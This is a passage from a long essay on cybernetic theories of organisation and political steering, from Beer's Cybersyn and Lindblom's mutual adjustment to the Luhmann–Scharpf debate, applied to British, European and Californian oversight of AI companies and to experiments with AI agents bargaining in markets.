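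An alarm was supposed to go first to the firm's government-appointed manager, who had a set time to fix the problem. If the time ran out, the alarm went to the committee for the whole industry and then, if necessary, to CORFO's senior management. Beer called setting these time limits "designing freedom", since they determined how long a firm could handle its own problems without interference. But Medina reports that Isaquino Benadof, who led the Chilean software team, remembered his office processing the figures each day and sending the results straight to CORFO without notifying the firms' managers. The main protection for their autonomy was therefore missing in practice.

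The team had also intended to apply the model recursively, setting up the five functions in each plant, firm and industry committee. It planned to train workers' committees to use the system, but none of these management structures materialised.

### The strike of October 1972

In October 1972 truck owners began a national strike against the government, and shopkeepers, bank employees and professional associations joined it. Flores set up an emergency centre where officials read about 2,000 telex messages a day from across the country. They learned from these which roads were open, where fuel and raw materials were running short and which trucks were available. Gustavo Silva, then CORFO's executive secretary for energy, recalled that the network let the government coordinate 200 loyal trucks to counter the effects of 40,000 truckers being on strike.

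The government survived the strike, and the telex network clearly helped. It is harder to say how much, because the most enthusiastic accounts come from people who ran it, and because Allende also brought three senior military officers into the cabinet. Officials read the messages themselves and did not use most of the system, including the simulator and the operations room. The strike is good evidence for the value of fast communication, but it did not test Beer's five functions.

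After the strike, CORFO used the network to compile a daily report on production, transport and shortages, with data a few days old. Such statistics had previously taken six months to collect. This faster reporting may have been Cybersyn's most solid achievement, though it did not give the government more ways to respond. When truck owners struck again in August 1973, officials could still see which roads were open, but they could not stop people attacking the trucks. The armed forces overthrew Allende on 11 September, three days after he asked to have the operations room moved to the presidential palace.

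Flores concluded from the first strike that Cybersyn was still useful but could do nothing about inflation, falling copper prices, the lack of foreign credit or the threat of a coup. Beer, by contrast, concluded that cybernetics should be extended from production to distribution and consumption. Jacobin's *The Misadventures of Cybersyn* (2024) is harsher than either man, calling the project a masterful branding effort. That is a fair description of the operations room, which became famous without ever being used, but not of the telex network.

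### Could evidence count against the model?

Cybersyn ended too early to test the model, and most other evidence comes from consultants' case studies. Beer listed uses in a bakery, steelmaking, insurance, ports, health services and several governments, but admitted that nobody had kept a systematic archive. Schwaninger and Scheef knew of no published report of a failed application. Consultants seldom publish failures, so the lack of such reports is weak evidence of how often the model works.

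Beer agreed that nobody can prove a model and that it should instead be judged by whether evidence could refute it. An organisation that flourished without one of the five functions would refute his. But somebody in almost any organisation does a little planning and settles a few disputes, so a determined analyst can usually find all five. Even if a function really is missing, Beer could reply that the organisation may yet fail. He wrote that large institutions such as universities and hospitals often operate "at the margins of viability", and that an organisation's days may be numbered even though it still exists. This reply is very hard to refute because it doesn't say when the organisation will fail.

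*Graham Berrisford on Beer and Ashby* (2019) suggests that the viable system model's successes owe more to the experience of Beer and other consultants than to the model itself. Case studies can't separate these two explanations, but comparing consultants who use the model with equally experienced ones who don't could.

Schwaninger and Scheef attempted a broader test. They collected 349 questionnaires, 261 of them usable, at a business congress in Klagenfurt, Austria, mostly from senior managers and owners. Forty questions measured how well developed the five functions were. The researchers could not observe viability directly, so they used organisational culture as a proxy, asking, for example, whether a firm was open or closed, and modest or arrogant.

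Operations, coordination, adaptation and identity were each associated with a healthier culture. Together with present management and the firm's age and size, they accounted for nearly half of the variation in culture scores. Present management, however, had a slightly negative association with culture across all the firms, and a more clearly negative one among the 80 small firms. Firms with uneven functions did not have worse cultures than firms with balanced ones, although Beer's theory treats imbalance as a serious fault.

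Schwaninger and Scheef concluded that their study strongly corroborates the model, but the data cannot support so strong a conclusion. The same person rated both the functions and the culture of each firm, so managers who liked their employer may have given high marks to both. A firm with a modest, open culture can also go bankrupt, and the link with financial results was inconclusive. The researchers explained the poor result for present management by proposing that central management had taken new forms that their questions did not capture. That could be true, but it also shows how easily a bad result can be explained without revising the model.

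A more basic limitation of the survey was that every firm in it was still in business. To find out whether the five functions are necessary, researchers would also have to study organisations that failed. Beer proposed something close to this, a small team of "organizational pathologists" who would rush to failing organisations, try to save them, and carry out a post-mortem on any that did not survive. If the team recorded which functions were working before it knew whether an organisation would survive, its findings would test the model much better than another survey of survivors.

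### Autonomy and central command

Chilean magazines compared Cybersyn to Big Brother, and *New Scientist* in Britain accused it of excessive centralisation. Brazil's military government and South Africa's apartheid government invited Beer to build similar systems, which suggests they did not see such systems as a threat to central power.

Beer replied that the tools belonged to a larger design, in which factories ran their own affairs and workers took part in management. When he suggested that the president filled function 5 in the Chilean state, Allende answered that the people did. Beer warned that a government that adopted the tools but otherwise kept its old system could use them for oppression. Chile nevertheless adopted the tools without most of the rest of the design, and nothing in a telex network or a statistical filter prevents a government from doing so.

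The model supports autonomy because managers at the centre can never have enough variety to run every factory themselves. Swann builds on this part of Beer's work in *Towards an Anarchist Cybernetics*, reading it as support for participatory organisation with little or no command from above. But the argument is about efficiency, so it justifies leaving a factory alone only as long as doing so serves the whole. Beer accepted that the centre must sometimes sacrifice one division's needs to those of others, and that only the top can settle such conflicts. He also wrote that people who find a system oppressive can leave it, which is usually true of employees but often not of citizens of a dictatorship. Werner Ulrich went further, criticising Cybersyn over who had chosen its purposes.

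### Decisions that nobody answers for

The economist Dan Davies revived Beer's ideas in *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024). Davies asks why large organisations make decisions that nobody in them seems to have made. His main answer is what he calls an accountability sink, a rule or procedure that separates the people a decision affects from anyone who could change it. For example, a passenger bumped from an overbooked flight can complain only to the gate staff, who did not make the policy and cannot change it. The managers who made it never meet the passenger.

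In one of his examples, KLM staff at Amsterdam's airport put 440 squirrels through a shredder in 1999 because the animals had arrived without the right import papers. The agriculture ministry had a rule for such cases, and the airline had a procedure for carrying it out. Neither gave the staff a good way to say that the result was monstrous, so in Beer's terms the organisation had no working alarm signal.

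Accountability sinks persist partly because they are useful. A clerk who has no power to make exceptions cannot be bribed to make one, and a fixed rule lets an office handle thousands of cases without arguing over each. The rule is a form of attenuation, and it does harm when it also filters out evidence of its own terrible results. Davies thinks many companies have made this worse by concentrating on returns to shareholders and taking on heavy debt, which leaves them little room to adapt or pursue any other purpose. An automated decision can also become an accountability sink if the staff who deal with the public cannot explain or overrule it.

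### British oversight of AI

The five functions can serve as a checklist for the public oversight of AI, though nobody has shown that all five are necessary. In a white paper of March 2023, the British government left the task to existing regulators, such as those for medicines, finance and data protection, and gave them five general principles to apply. These regulators are the operations of the oversight system. They know their own fields and have legal powers there, such as the medicines regulator's power to order a dangerous medical device off the market.

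Coordination is incomplete. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum brings together the regulators for competition, data protection, communications and finance, but not the medicines regulator. Present management is weaker. Officials in the technology department follow risks across fields, but they cannot move staff between regulators or order an independent regulator to take up a problem. If a harm falls between two regulators' responsibilities, nobody has the job of assigning it to either one.

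Adaptation is the strongest of the higher functions. The AI Security Institute, which the government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, studies what advanced models can do and what they may soon be able to do. It also does some of an auditor's work by testing models before release. However, it is not a regulator, and it depends on companies agreeing to give it access. Britain is therefore better able to foresee problems than to act on them, the kind of imbalance between adaptation and present management that Beer warned about.

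Identity and policy were still unsettled at the end of 2025. The government wanted both to attract AI companies and to protect the public from what they might build, and its five principles were not legally binding. It had announced in July 2024 that it would seek to legislate on the most powerful models, but had not yet introduced a bill. There was also no general alarm channel. Patients and doctors can report faulty medical devices, including software, directly to the medicines regulator through its Yellow Card scheme, but someone harmed by an AI system used in hiring first has to work out which regulator to tell.

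This diagnosis depends on where one draws the system's boundary, and Beer admitted that such boundaries are arbitrary. One could instead treat the AI companies and their overseers as a single system, with the companies as its operations and the regulators as part of its present management. But present management would still be weak, because at the end of 2025 no British body had a specific power to stop a company releasing an advanced model.

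## Coordination by mutual adjustment, without a central controller

Beer's model assigns coordination and present management to particular parts of an organisation. The American political scientist Charles Lindblom thought governments could often do without such parts. He first examined how one official makes a decision, then how the decisions of many officials come to fit together.

### Small steps instead of a full plan

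Lindblom (1959), in *The science of "muddling" through*, imagined an administrator who has to make policy on inflation. In practice, such an administrator picks a simple goal such as level prices, keeps one or two others in mind, compares a few policies that differ slightly from the present one, and expects to revise the choice before long. This method became known as incrementalism. Nobody has the time or knowledge to rank every relevant value, from full employment to the protection of small savings, list every possible policy, from central control of all prices to no controls at all, and calculate which policy achieves the most.

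Lindblom (1961), in *Decision-Making in Taxation and Expenditures*, applied the argument to the 2,000-page American federal budget. He compared officials with shoppers. A woman buying a car compares two or three cars without first deciding how much she values speed, status and colour, and she may find out only then that she cares about the colour. Officials likewise discover how much inflation they would accept for lower unemployment when they have to choose between two actual policies. Unlike a thermostat, which needs a setting before it can operate, an incremental decision-maker works out the reference value while making choices.

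Incrementalism controls through feedback with low gain. An official who takes small steps can manage with a poor model of the economy, because a mistake does little damage before the next decision corrects it. Small corrections also work well when feedback is delayed, but they may be too weak for a problem that grows quickly.

### How rival groups coordinate

An official who considers only a few values will neglect important consequences, but Lindblom argued that somebody else would usually attend to them. In his 1959 article, as Leslie Pal recounts in *Assessing incrementalism*, he claimed that every important interest has a watchdog.

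Lindblom's 1961 paper gives the example of a president who wants to build more highways, for the sake of defence, economic development and lighter traffic. The president ignores how the money is divided among the states, what happens to the profits of toll roads, and whose homes are in the way. States and toll-road authorities object in Congress and get the plan changed. Other groups wait, then put pressure on the officials who carry it out. Years later, churches notice that people are out driving on Sundays and look for ways to win them back, perhaps without connecting this to the highways.

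Lindblom called this process partisan mutual adjustment and described it at length in *The Intelligence of Democracy* (1965). A partisan here is anyone who pursues their own goals, whether or not they belong to a party. The adjustment takes three forms, which the table illustrates with some invented details.

| Form | What a group does | In the highway programme |
|---|---|---|
| Atomistic | Ignores its effects on others, who then adjust | Planners never think about churches, which later change their own activities |
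| Deferential | Avoids harming another group | Planners keep away from a forest that another agency protects |
| Strategic | Persuades, bargains or applies pressure | Toll-road owners drop their opposition in return for compensation |

People can agree on a policy without agreeing on its purpose. One legislator may support a sales tax because it pays for schools, and another because it allows a lower income tax. Nobody has to decide which of them is right. As in Easton's model, the system has no single reference value.

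The atomistic form resembles a competitive market, where prices act as the signals. In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek gave the example of tin. If a source of tin dries up, or somebody finds a new use for the metal, its price rises and thousands of firms use less of it, without needing to know the reason. But a price reflects only the costs that buyers and sellers bear, so a steelworks' smoke does not make its steel more expensive unless somebody makes the owner pay for the damage.

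### A bargain over the Missouri River

Lindblom's real example of bargaining was the Pick–Sloan plan for the Missouri River. In the early 1940s two federal agencies had rival plans for the river. Colonel Lewis Pick of the Army Corps of Engineers wanted to control floods and keep the lower river deep enough for barges. Glenn Sloan of the Bureau of Reclamation wanted to store water upstream for irrigation and electricity. The plans competed for the same water, since any that farmers used in Montana would not reach the barges in Missouri. President Roosevelt favoured a single authority for the whole valley, which would have taken the work away from both agencies. In October 1944 the agencies' representatives met in Omaha and merged the plans within two days, each side accepting most of the other's projects. Congress approved the result that December.

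The agencies had coordinated without a central planner and without settling whether barges mattered more than irrigation. They did so largely by combining their lists of projects, which was easy because taxpayers would cover the cost. The plan harmed people living on the river's Native American reservations far more than it harmed taxpayers. Its Garrison Dam flooded about 152,000 acres, or around a quarter, of the Fort Berthold reservation in North Dakota and forced some 325 families to move. The tribes protested, but neither agency had needed their consent. Congress awarded the tribes a further $149 million in 1992, but the reservoir remains.

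Lindblom acknowledged in 1961 that mutual adjustment works well only under certain conditions, which research had yet to define. The Missouri bargain suggests four. First, every important interest needs a defender who has something to offer or withhold, and the tribes had spokesmen but very little bargaining power. Second, errors have to show early, which is difficult with a dam because it can't be tested by flooding a small part of the valley first. Third, people must be able to correct a step after taking it. Fourth, they need time to react before others commit themselves, and the two days in Omaha were too short for that.

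### Rules for changing the rules

The tribes also had no way to change who took part in the bargain. Elinor and Vincent Ostrom, who studied how communities govern themselves, made the power to change rules central to their theory. Lewis and Aligica (2024), in *The Ostroms on self-governance*, trace much of this theory to Ashby, whom Vincent Ostrom got to know at Stanford in 1955–56.

The Ostroms used Ashby's law to defend overlapping local authorities. They called this arrangement a polycentric system, in which each authority is formally independent of the others. A town might run its own police patrols, share a crime laboratory with its neighbours and call on the state in an emergency. Towns can try different arrangements and copy what works, and a larger authority can step in if a smaller one fails. In the early 1970s Elinor Ostrom and colleagues compared three suburbs of Indianapolis that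 had their own police with three similar neighbourhoods that relied on the city's. The suburbs' residents generally reported better service. The sample was small, but the finding went against a common belief that merging small police departments would improve policing.

The Ostroms' emphasis on levels of rules also follows Ashby. He imagined an autopilot mistakenly set to give positive feedback, so that each correction sends the aeroplane further off course. Something outside the loop has to change the setting, because everything the autopilot does follows from it.

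Suppose an irrigation scheme gives the most water to whoever used the most last year. Farmers then waste water to protect their share, and stricter enforcement makes matters worse. They need a meeting with the power to rewrite the rule. In the Ostroms' terms, operational rules govern everyday conduct, collective-choice rules govern how operational rules are changed, and constitutional rules govern who may take part in changing them. Farmers who can't reach the two higher levels are, in Elinor Ostrom's phrase, "stuck in a single-tier world".

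Ashby's argument also applies to the meeting, since its own procedures may be faulty and need correcting from outside, and so on without end. Lewis and Aligica suggest that levels can correct one another in a circle, as when citizens amend the constitution that binds them. This is a plausible account of how self-government can work, but correction isn't guaranteed, because farmers who profit from a bad water rule may also control the meeting.

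### Objections and Lindblom's replies

In a published comment on Lindblom's 1961 paper, the economist Abram Bergson suspected that officials who neglect something because they expect others to deal with it would often be disappointed. Another commentator, Gerhard Colm, asked how unborn generations could express their preferences. Lindblom had no good answer. Living people can speak for future generations, but future generations can't dismiss a representative who betrays them.

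In 1964 the Israeli political scientist Yehezkel Dror argued that small steps make sense only if present policies are broadly satisfactory and both the problem and the means of dealing with it stay much the same. Otherwise, he thought, incrementalism gives officials an excuse for inertia. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni pointed out in 1967 that many small decisions carry out an earlier large one. For instance, Congress raised spending on space exploration year by year, but only after deciding in 1958 to have a space programme. Etzioni proposed "mixed scanning", a broad look at the whole field combined with close study of the parts that seem to need it.

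Etzioni also objected that bargaining favours the powerful. Lindblom came to agree, at least about business. In *Politics and Markets* (1977) he argued that companies have a privileged position because governments depend on them for jobs and investment but cannot order them to invest. Officials therefore try to keep companies content, often without being lobbied. Lindblom also thought business influenced public opinion so strongly that some questions, such as how much power corporations should have, were rarely debated. If he was right, some interests go undefended because people have not recognised that they have them.

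Charles Lindblom defended small steps in "Still Muddling, Not Yet Through" (1979). He argued that frequent small changes can transform a policy faster than a large change that opponents keep blocking. Ten annual increases of 7%, for example, almost double a budget. He conceded that mutual adjustment deals badly with the largest questions, but said that unequal power distorts central decisions as well as mutual adjustment.

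Later research partly supports Lindblom. *Incrementalism dead yet flourishing* concludes that the evidence for his criticism of comprehensive planning has grown stronger since 1959. His full strategy has almost disappeared, but its main rules of thumb are widely used in many applied fields, often in combination with the optimising methods he distrusted. His account of change is weaker. *Lindblom's lament* observes that he said very little about why governments often do nothing, and Baumgartner's budget figures show sudden jumps as well as small steps.

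### Which conditions AI strains

Some decisions about AI are hard to reverse. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, cannot recall the copies, even if people later find that the model helps criminals. Offering the model through the company's own servers is closer to Lindblom's method of small steps, because the company can start with a few customers, watch what happens and withdraw access.

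Institutions also have less time to react to AI. The churches in the highway example could take years to notice that attendance was falling, but a professional association that took years to notice a fast-growing harm from AI would probably respond too late.

AI might, on the other hand, defend interests that have no defenders. A small charity cannot read a 2,000-page budget, but an AI agent could read it and draft an objection the same day. Whether this would help depends partly on how well such agents bargain and whether the people they represent can judge how well they are bargaining.

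Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which AI agents acted for both buyers and sellers. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees each had a budget of $100 and told the company's AI model, Claude, what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents bargained without consulting them and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Participants were broadly satisfied, and 46% said they would pay for such a service.

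The company also ran three other versions of the market for comparison. In two of them, each participant had an even chance of getting a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. The median price was $12. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. Opus sold one broken bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. Yet participants rated both models' deals as equally fair. Of the 28 people who had each model once in these mixed markets, 17 preferred their overall results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, a split that chance could easily produce. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no reliable difference.

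These were small sums among colleagues, but the result matters for mutual adjustment, which relies on people noticing when they have lost. Someone who doesn't know that her agent got a poor price has no reason to complain or switch to a better agent. Published prices for similar items would help her judge the price of a bicycle, but would help less with a one-off bargain such as the compensation for a flooded farm.

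Competition may also reward speed over quality. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, simulated a market in which customers' agents dealt with the agents of fictional restaurants and contractors. The best models came close to the ideal outcome when the search system worked perfectly, but results got much worse as the market grew. All the models strongly favoured the first offer they received, so replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage of offering better quality. A restaurant in such a market gains more from answering faster than from cooking better, so the competition that the Ostroms counted on to correct errors would not correct bad cooking. The simulation used models from 2025, and later ones may compare offers more carefully. A market's designers could also make agents wait for several offers.

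Other researchers have found costlier mistakes. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), one AI agent played the buyer and another the seller of real consumer products. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026), a review of research on such negotiations, reports that some agents perform much better than others and that agents have overspent and made unreasonable purchases.

Neither Project Deal nor Magentic Marketplace tested agents bargaining over public policy, where using the same model on every side could be a problem. Lindblom could accept that each group neglects some consequences of a policy because he expected different groups to neglect different ones. If the agents of toll-road owners, drivers and churches all run on one company's model, they may overlook the same consequence, and nobody will object until people feel its effects. Using models from several companies would reduce this risk,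 but by less if the companies train them on much the same data.

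## Whether politics can steer other parts of society

Lindblom doubted that governments needed a central planner. German social scientists debated the more basic question of whether a government can deliberately change an economy or a health system at all.

### From planning to doubt

After the Second World War, West Germans had to build a democratic state that could serve the public good, and planning looked like a way to do it. In *Steering*, Mayntz describes a "planning euphoria" in the late 1960s. Social scientists adopted the word *Steuerung* (steering) to translate the English "control", which they knew from cybernetics and the systems theory of the American sociologist Talcott Parsons. Their model had four parts: somebody who steers, usually a government; instruments, chiefly laws; a goal; and a target group.

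In the late 1960s, researchers began to study why many reforms had missed their goals, and they found faults in every part of the model. A ministry that pays firms to train more apprentices, for example, may have misunderstood why firms train so few, or its budget may be too small to change their minds. Local officials may hand out the money carelessly, and firms may relabel people they would have trained anyway. Mayntz (2004), in *Governance Theory als fortentwickelte Steuerungstheorie?*, therefore separates a government's capacity to steer from the steerability of the people it addresses. She also counts an attempt as steering even if it fails.

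Most of these researchers wanted to know when politics can steer other parts of society. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann (1927–1998) came to think that such steering was impossible.

### Luhmann's argument

Paetau (2013) notes in *Niklas Luhmann and Cybernetics* that Luhmann used cybernetic principles but did not call his theory cybernetic. Luhmann divided modern society into systems that each specialise in one function and sort everything by one distinction, which he called a code. If a factory poisons a river, each system deals with a different problem.

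| System | Code | What the poisoned river becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Legal or illegal | Did the factory break the terms of its permit? |
| Economy | Pay or don't pay | Does a filter cost less than the fine? |
| Science | True or false | Which substance killed the fish? |
| Politics | Government or opposition | Will the scandal cost the government votes? |

The argument then runs in four steps.

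1. The systems consist of communications, not people. A judge takes part in the legal system when she gives a verdict and in the economy when she buys lunch.
2. A communication can connect only to others in the same code. A verdict can answer a legal claim, but a payment to the judge cannot.
3. A message from outside therefore arrives as a mere disturbance, or "irritation", which the system has to turn into information of its own kind. In a passage that Mölders (2021) quotes in *Irritation Design*, Luhmann says that politics reacts to ecological problems with rhetoric, the economy with higher prices and science with research projects.
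4. Steering means trying to reduce a difference, such as the gap between the pollution there is and the pollution the government wants. But the economy works only on differences in its own terms, such as the gap between costs and income.

Luhmann concluded that the political system can steer only itself. He accepted that its decisions have enormous effects on the rest of society, but he held that these effects are no longer steering and that nobody can steer them. He compared economic policy to a rain dance, and the welfare state to an attempt to get more milk by inflating the cows. In cybernetic terms, the government is a disturbance to another controller with its own reference value. A new pollution rule may lead a factory to fit a filter and advertise its clean production, or it may lead the factory to close.

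### Scharpf's reply

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf debated Luhmann at a congress in Darmstadt in September 1988. *Auf der Suche nach der Problemlösungsfähigkeit der Politik* (Hepp and Schmidt, 2017) reprints his contribution. Scharpf began with cases where steering had plainly worked. Oil companies had protested against unleaded petrol but sold it once environmental policy required it. German schools had introduced the "new mathematics" and later dropped it, both times in response to politicians. He admitted choosing trivial examples, because Luhmann had never drawn a clear line between steering and mere influence.

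His main objection was that Luhmann had left out organisations and the people in them. A code may limit what people can say in court, but a company can't communicate only in terms of money. It employs lawyers to deal with the law and scientists to do research. Officials can also learn how people in other fields think. A finance minister can work out how speculators will react to a devaluation without speculating in currencies.

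Luhmann replied that anyone who sets a purpose in the world must then play with that purpose against the world, and this cannot go as planned. Scharpf agreed that no single actor could win such a game, but he thought several organisations could sometimes steer together if each controlled part of the necessary resources and took the others' likely moves into account. Game theory can predict how such groups will behave, even when the result is unwelcome.

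On this account, how easily a government can steer a group depends on how the group is organised. A government can influence separate units, such as schools, one at a time. Competing firms are harder to steer because each worries that its rivals will ignore the rule, and harder still if some rivals are abroad. A well-organised profession can take over some of the government's work, but it can also block what the government wants. Scharpf conceded that failed and abandoned attempts at steering outnumber the successes.

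Part of this dispute is about what to call steering. When oil companies switch to unleaded petrol to avoid a fine, Luhmann can say that the economy has adjusted itself, and Scharpf can say that the government has steered it. The difference doesn't matter to anyone who wants less lead in the air, as long as governments can predict the adjustment well enough to get what they aimed for. By 1991 Luhmann himself had written that successful interventions in other systems are possible and common, as Scharpf (1991) reports in *Die Handlungsfähigkeit des Staates am Ende des zwanzigsten Jahrhunderts*. Whether anyone could predict when they would succeed remained in dispute.

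### Four countries and one profession

Scharpf's best evidence came from his 1987 book on the stagflation of the 1970s, when unemployment and inflation rose together. Spending more to create jobs tends to raise prices, while cutting spending to hold prices down tends to raise unemployment. A government can fight both at once only with help from others, for instance if trade unions accept smaller wage rises while the government protects jobs. Scharpf compared four countries that social democrats governed for most of the decade.

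| Country | Did the central bank support the government's policy? | Did unions hold wages back? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | Yes | Yes | Low unemployment, moderate inflation |
| Sweden | Yes | Not in the mid-1970s | Low unemployment, higher inflation |
| West Germany | No, the independent Bundesbank put stable prices first | Yes | Low inflation, over a million unemployed |
| Britain | Yes | For about two years from 1975 | High inflation, rising unemployment |

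All four economies ran on the same code of paying and not paying, so the code cannot explain why their results differed. The organisation of unions and central banks might explain it, but the four countries differ in many other ways too, and which countries succeeded kept changing. In their December 2004 lecture *Politische Steuerung*, Mayntz and Scharpf list Japan and Germany as the successes of the 1980s, and the United States, Britain, Denmark and the Netherlands among those of the 1990s. They compare governments to the crews of different boats in a regatta, each trying to hold a rough course with an unreliable compass in changing weather. They also admit that the successes could be treated as chance variation, as Luhmann did.

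German health care offers better evidence because it comes close to being a case in which the organisations changed but the code did not. The sociologist Renate Mayntz, who founded the Max Planck Institute in Cologne where Scharpf also worked, studied why reforms there kept failing. She found that political resistance from groups able to act together explained the failures more than the closure of the medical system did. Scharpf's 1991 article describes a reform that had some success, in which the government moved bargaining over doctors' fees from individual, competing health insurance funds to federations of funds. Doctors still distinguished the sick from the healthy as before, but they now faced a stronger negotiator. The change in bargaining accounted for most of the cost control achieved by then.

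### The ungovernability that did not arrive

In 1975 Michel Crozier, Samuel Huntington and Joji Watanuki warned in *The Crisis of Democracy*, a report to the Trilateral Commission, that citizens' growing demands could overload democratic governments. They feared a positive feedback loop in which parties compete by promising more, voters come to expect what they were promised, and the next election starts from higher expectations. Similar warnings were common in West Germany. In *Soziale Dynamik und politische Steuerung*, Mayntz (1997) remarks that it was odd for people to feel so powerless when governments were trying to steer more than ever before.

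The first half of the forecast came true. Mayntz and Scharpf describe excessive wage rises and ever more generous public services, followed by inflation, higher taxes and growing debt. Then governments stopped the escalation. West Germany did so quietly by containing costs, while the Bundesbank kept money tight. Britain, the United States and New Zealand turned much more sharply towards free markets. The forecasters had noticed the positive feedback but underestimated the negative feedback from voters, who also dislike inflation and taxes and can elect politicians who promise to reduce them.

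However, the sharper turn did lasting harm to governments' ability to steer, because they abolished controls on moving capital abroad. As long as investors had to keep their money at home, the state could largely determine the lowest after-tax return they would accept. Once they could invest anywhere, each government had to offer them attractive conditions, which limited what it could tax and spend.

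Mayntz and Scharpf asked in their lecture whether this proved Luhmann right. They agreed that governments steered their economies less precisely than three decades earlier, but blamed political decisions rather than the economy's nature as a closed system. International trade and investment had peaked just before the First World War, collapsed between the wars, and regained that level only at the end of the 1980s. Governments had once closed their economies to foreign trade and investment, so nothing in the nature of an economy forced them to open up. The ideas behind the turn also reached politicians as arguments, not as mere disturbances. For example, Oxford economists held a seminar for James Callaghan's British cabinet.

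This answers Luhmann's claim about communication better than his claim about effects. Mayntz and Scharpf accept that governments may have misjudged the consequences of opening their economies. A decision with enormous effects that its makers did not foresee is close to what Luhmann described.

Mayntz later became more pessimistic. In *Steering*, written after the coronavirus pandemic began, she still held that small-scale steering is part of political life. But she concluded that steering as the forceful guidance of a process to a definite end "becomes an illusion" in today's world, because deliberate actions and their wider effects depend on one another in too many ways. Wansleben (2020) also expects state-led solutions to become less effective. Mayntz's conclusion is a judgement at the end of a survey, not the result of a new study. The treaty that phased out CFCs is a counterexample, though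 ozone depletion was easier to control than most problems.

### Steering through context

The German sociologist Helmut Willke and legal theorist Gunther Teubner accepted much of Luhmann's theory but still looked for a way for politics to steer other parts of society. In 1984 they proposed that the state should set the conditions under which another system steers itself, an approach they called decentralised contextual steering. In Willke's account, the aim is to get a system to consider its effects on other systems and limit itself to options they can tolerate.

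Teubner's legal version of this idea is reflexive law, which regulates how an organisation makes decisions but leaves the decisions to the organisation. A conventional safety law might set a maximum speed for every machine in a factory. A reflexive law might instead require the factory to have a safety committee, give workers seats on it and let it stop a machine. The state then needs far less variety because it doesn't have to know every machine, though it still has to make sure the committee isn't a sham.

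The difficulty is getting the organisation to reflect. Mölders points out that very few of the messages around a system disturb it, and fewer still lead it to change course. Teubner later looked beyond the law to protest movements, journalists and campaign groups for the necessary pressure. When Shell planned to sink its Brent Spar oil platform in the Atlantic in 1995, motorists boycotted its petrol stations and the company dropped the plan. Mayntz and Scharpf observe that the boycott worked only because environmental campaigners explained it; Shell could not have worked out what to change from falling sales alone.

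A government can also let an industry write its own rules and threaten to legislate if it doesn't like them. Political scientists call this bargaining in the shadow of hierarchy. According to Scharpf, the threat makes agreement easier to reach, because nobody gains by holding out if the state can end the talks and impose a rule. The state gives up some control over the details and gains partners who know the field. But an organisation that can reach its goals on its own will join such talks only for a large reward. Voluntary agreements also tend to preserve the existing distribution of advantages, because those who would lose from a change can refuse it.

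### AI companies under the threat of law

Several AI companies wrote safety rules for themselves before any law required them to. Anthropic published a safety framework in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. These frameworks list dangerous abilities that each company will test its models for, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards it will add if a model has them.

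Under Luhmann's theory, these documents would be the economy's own reaction to a disturbance. On this reading, the companies treated public fear of catastrophe as a business concern, and responded with documents that reassured customers and investors and protected their reputations. OpenAI's revised framework of April 2025 fits this reading, because in it the company reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

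Scharpf's theory explains the same clause as a move in a prisoner's dilemma. Each company might prefer that all of them pay for safeguards, but none wants to pay alone. If Scharpf is right, a rule that binds all the competitors removes the reason for the clause. The same rule, if Luhmann is right, only gives each company a new cost to calculate, with results that nobody can direct.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI looks like bargaining in the shadow of hierarchy. The AI Act of 2024 let companies show that they met its requirements by following a code. Independent experts drafted the code with comments from nearly 1,000 participants, including the companies. If the code was late or inadequate, the European Commission could impose common rules instead. When the code appeared in July 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and xAI signed only the chapter on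 safety and security. Meta refused to sign, but the act still applied to it.

These companies all sell AI and have to make money, so the economic code alone does not predict which of them would sign. A defender of Luhmann could say that each company had calculated its own costs. That is probably true, but explaining the result then requires studying each company's position and strategy, which is Scharpf's method.

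The making of California's law also looks more like bargaining, in which AI companies had become what Scharpf called partners with a veto. In 2024 the state legislature passed a bill that would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In September 2025 Newsom signed a milder law, which Anthropic supported. It requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers.

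Luhmann's theory becomes more useful once the rules are in place. California's law is largely reflexive, because it leaves each company to set its own thresholds for danger. The European code goes further and names four risks that signatories must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Under both, however, the company first has to translate a public danger into its own procedures, which may amount to no more than paperwork.

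The size of the penalty affects how seriously a developer takes its legal duties. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and the main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so one violation costs any of them less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. Under the EU's AI Act, the maximum for a general-purpose model is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which gives the European penalty far more gain, in Deutsch's terms.

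Governments have other ways to put pressure on AI companies, which need permits for data centres, licences to export technology and, in some cases, public contracts. This dependence makes the companies easier to steer than an industry that could manage without the state. But a rule in one market may not bind a rival elsewhere, and governments competing for AI investment may hesitate to use this leverage.

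Scharpf accepted that departments within one organisation can be as narrowly focused as Luhmann's systems, with lawyers attending to the law and accountants to the money. An AI company may have safety researchers who take its framework seriously and sales staff who see it as an obstacle. The framework's effect on what the company does then depends largely on whether the researchers can delay a release that the sales staff want. A law could require companies to give somebody that power, much as a reflexive safety law lets a factory committee stop a machine.

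## Who sets the goals of a steering system

A thermostat holds a room at 20 °C because somebody set it to 20. The goal comes from outside the feedback loop. Nobody outside a society can set its goals in this way. Bargaining with doctors or AI companies may help a government reach its goals, but somebody inside the society has to choose them first.

### Authorities, loops and observers

In the simplest case, an outside authority sets the goal. Since 1997 Britain's finance minister has told the Bank of England what inflation rate to aim for, currently 2%, and the Bank has chosen interest rates to reach it. The European Central Bank comes closer to setting its own goal. Its treaty requires stable prices but gives no figure, and in 2021 the bank decided that this means 2% inflation.

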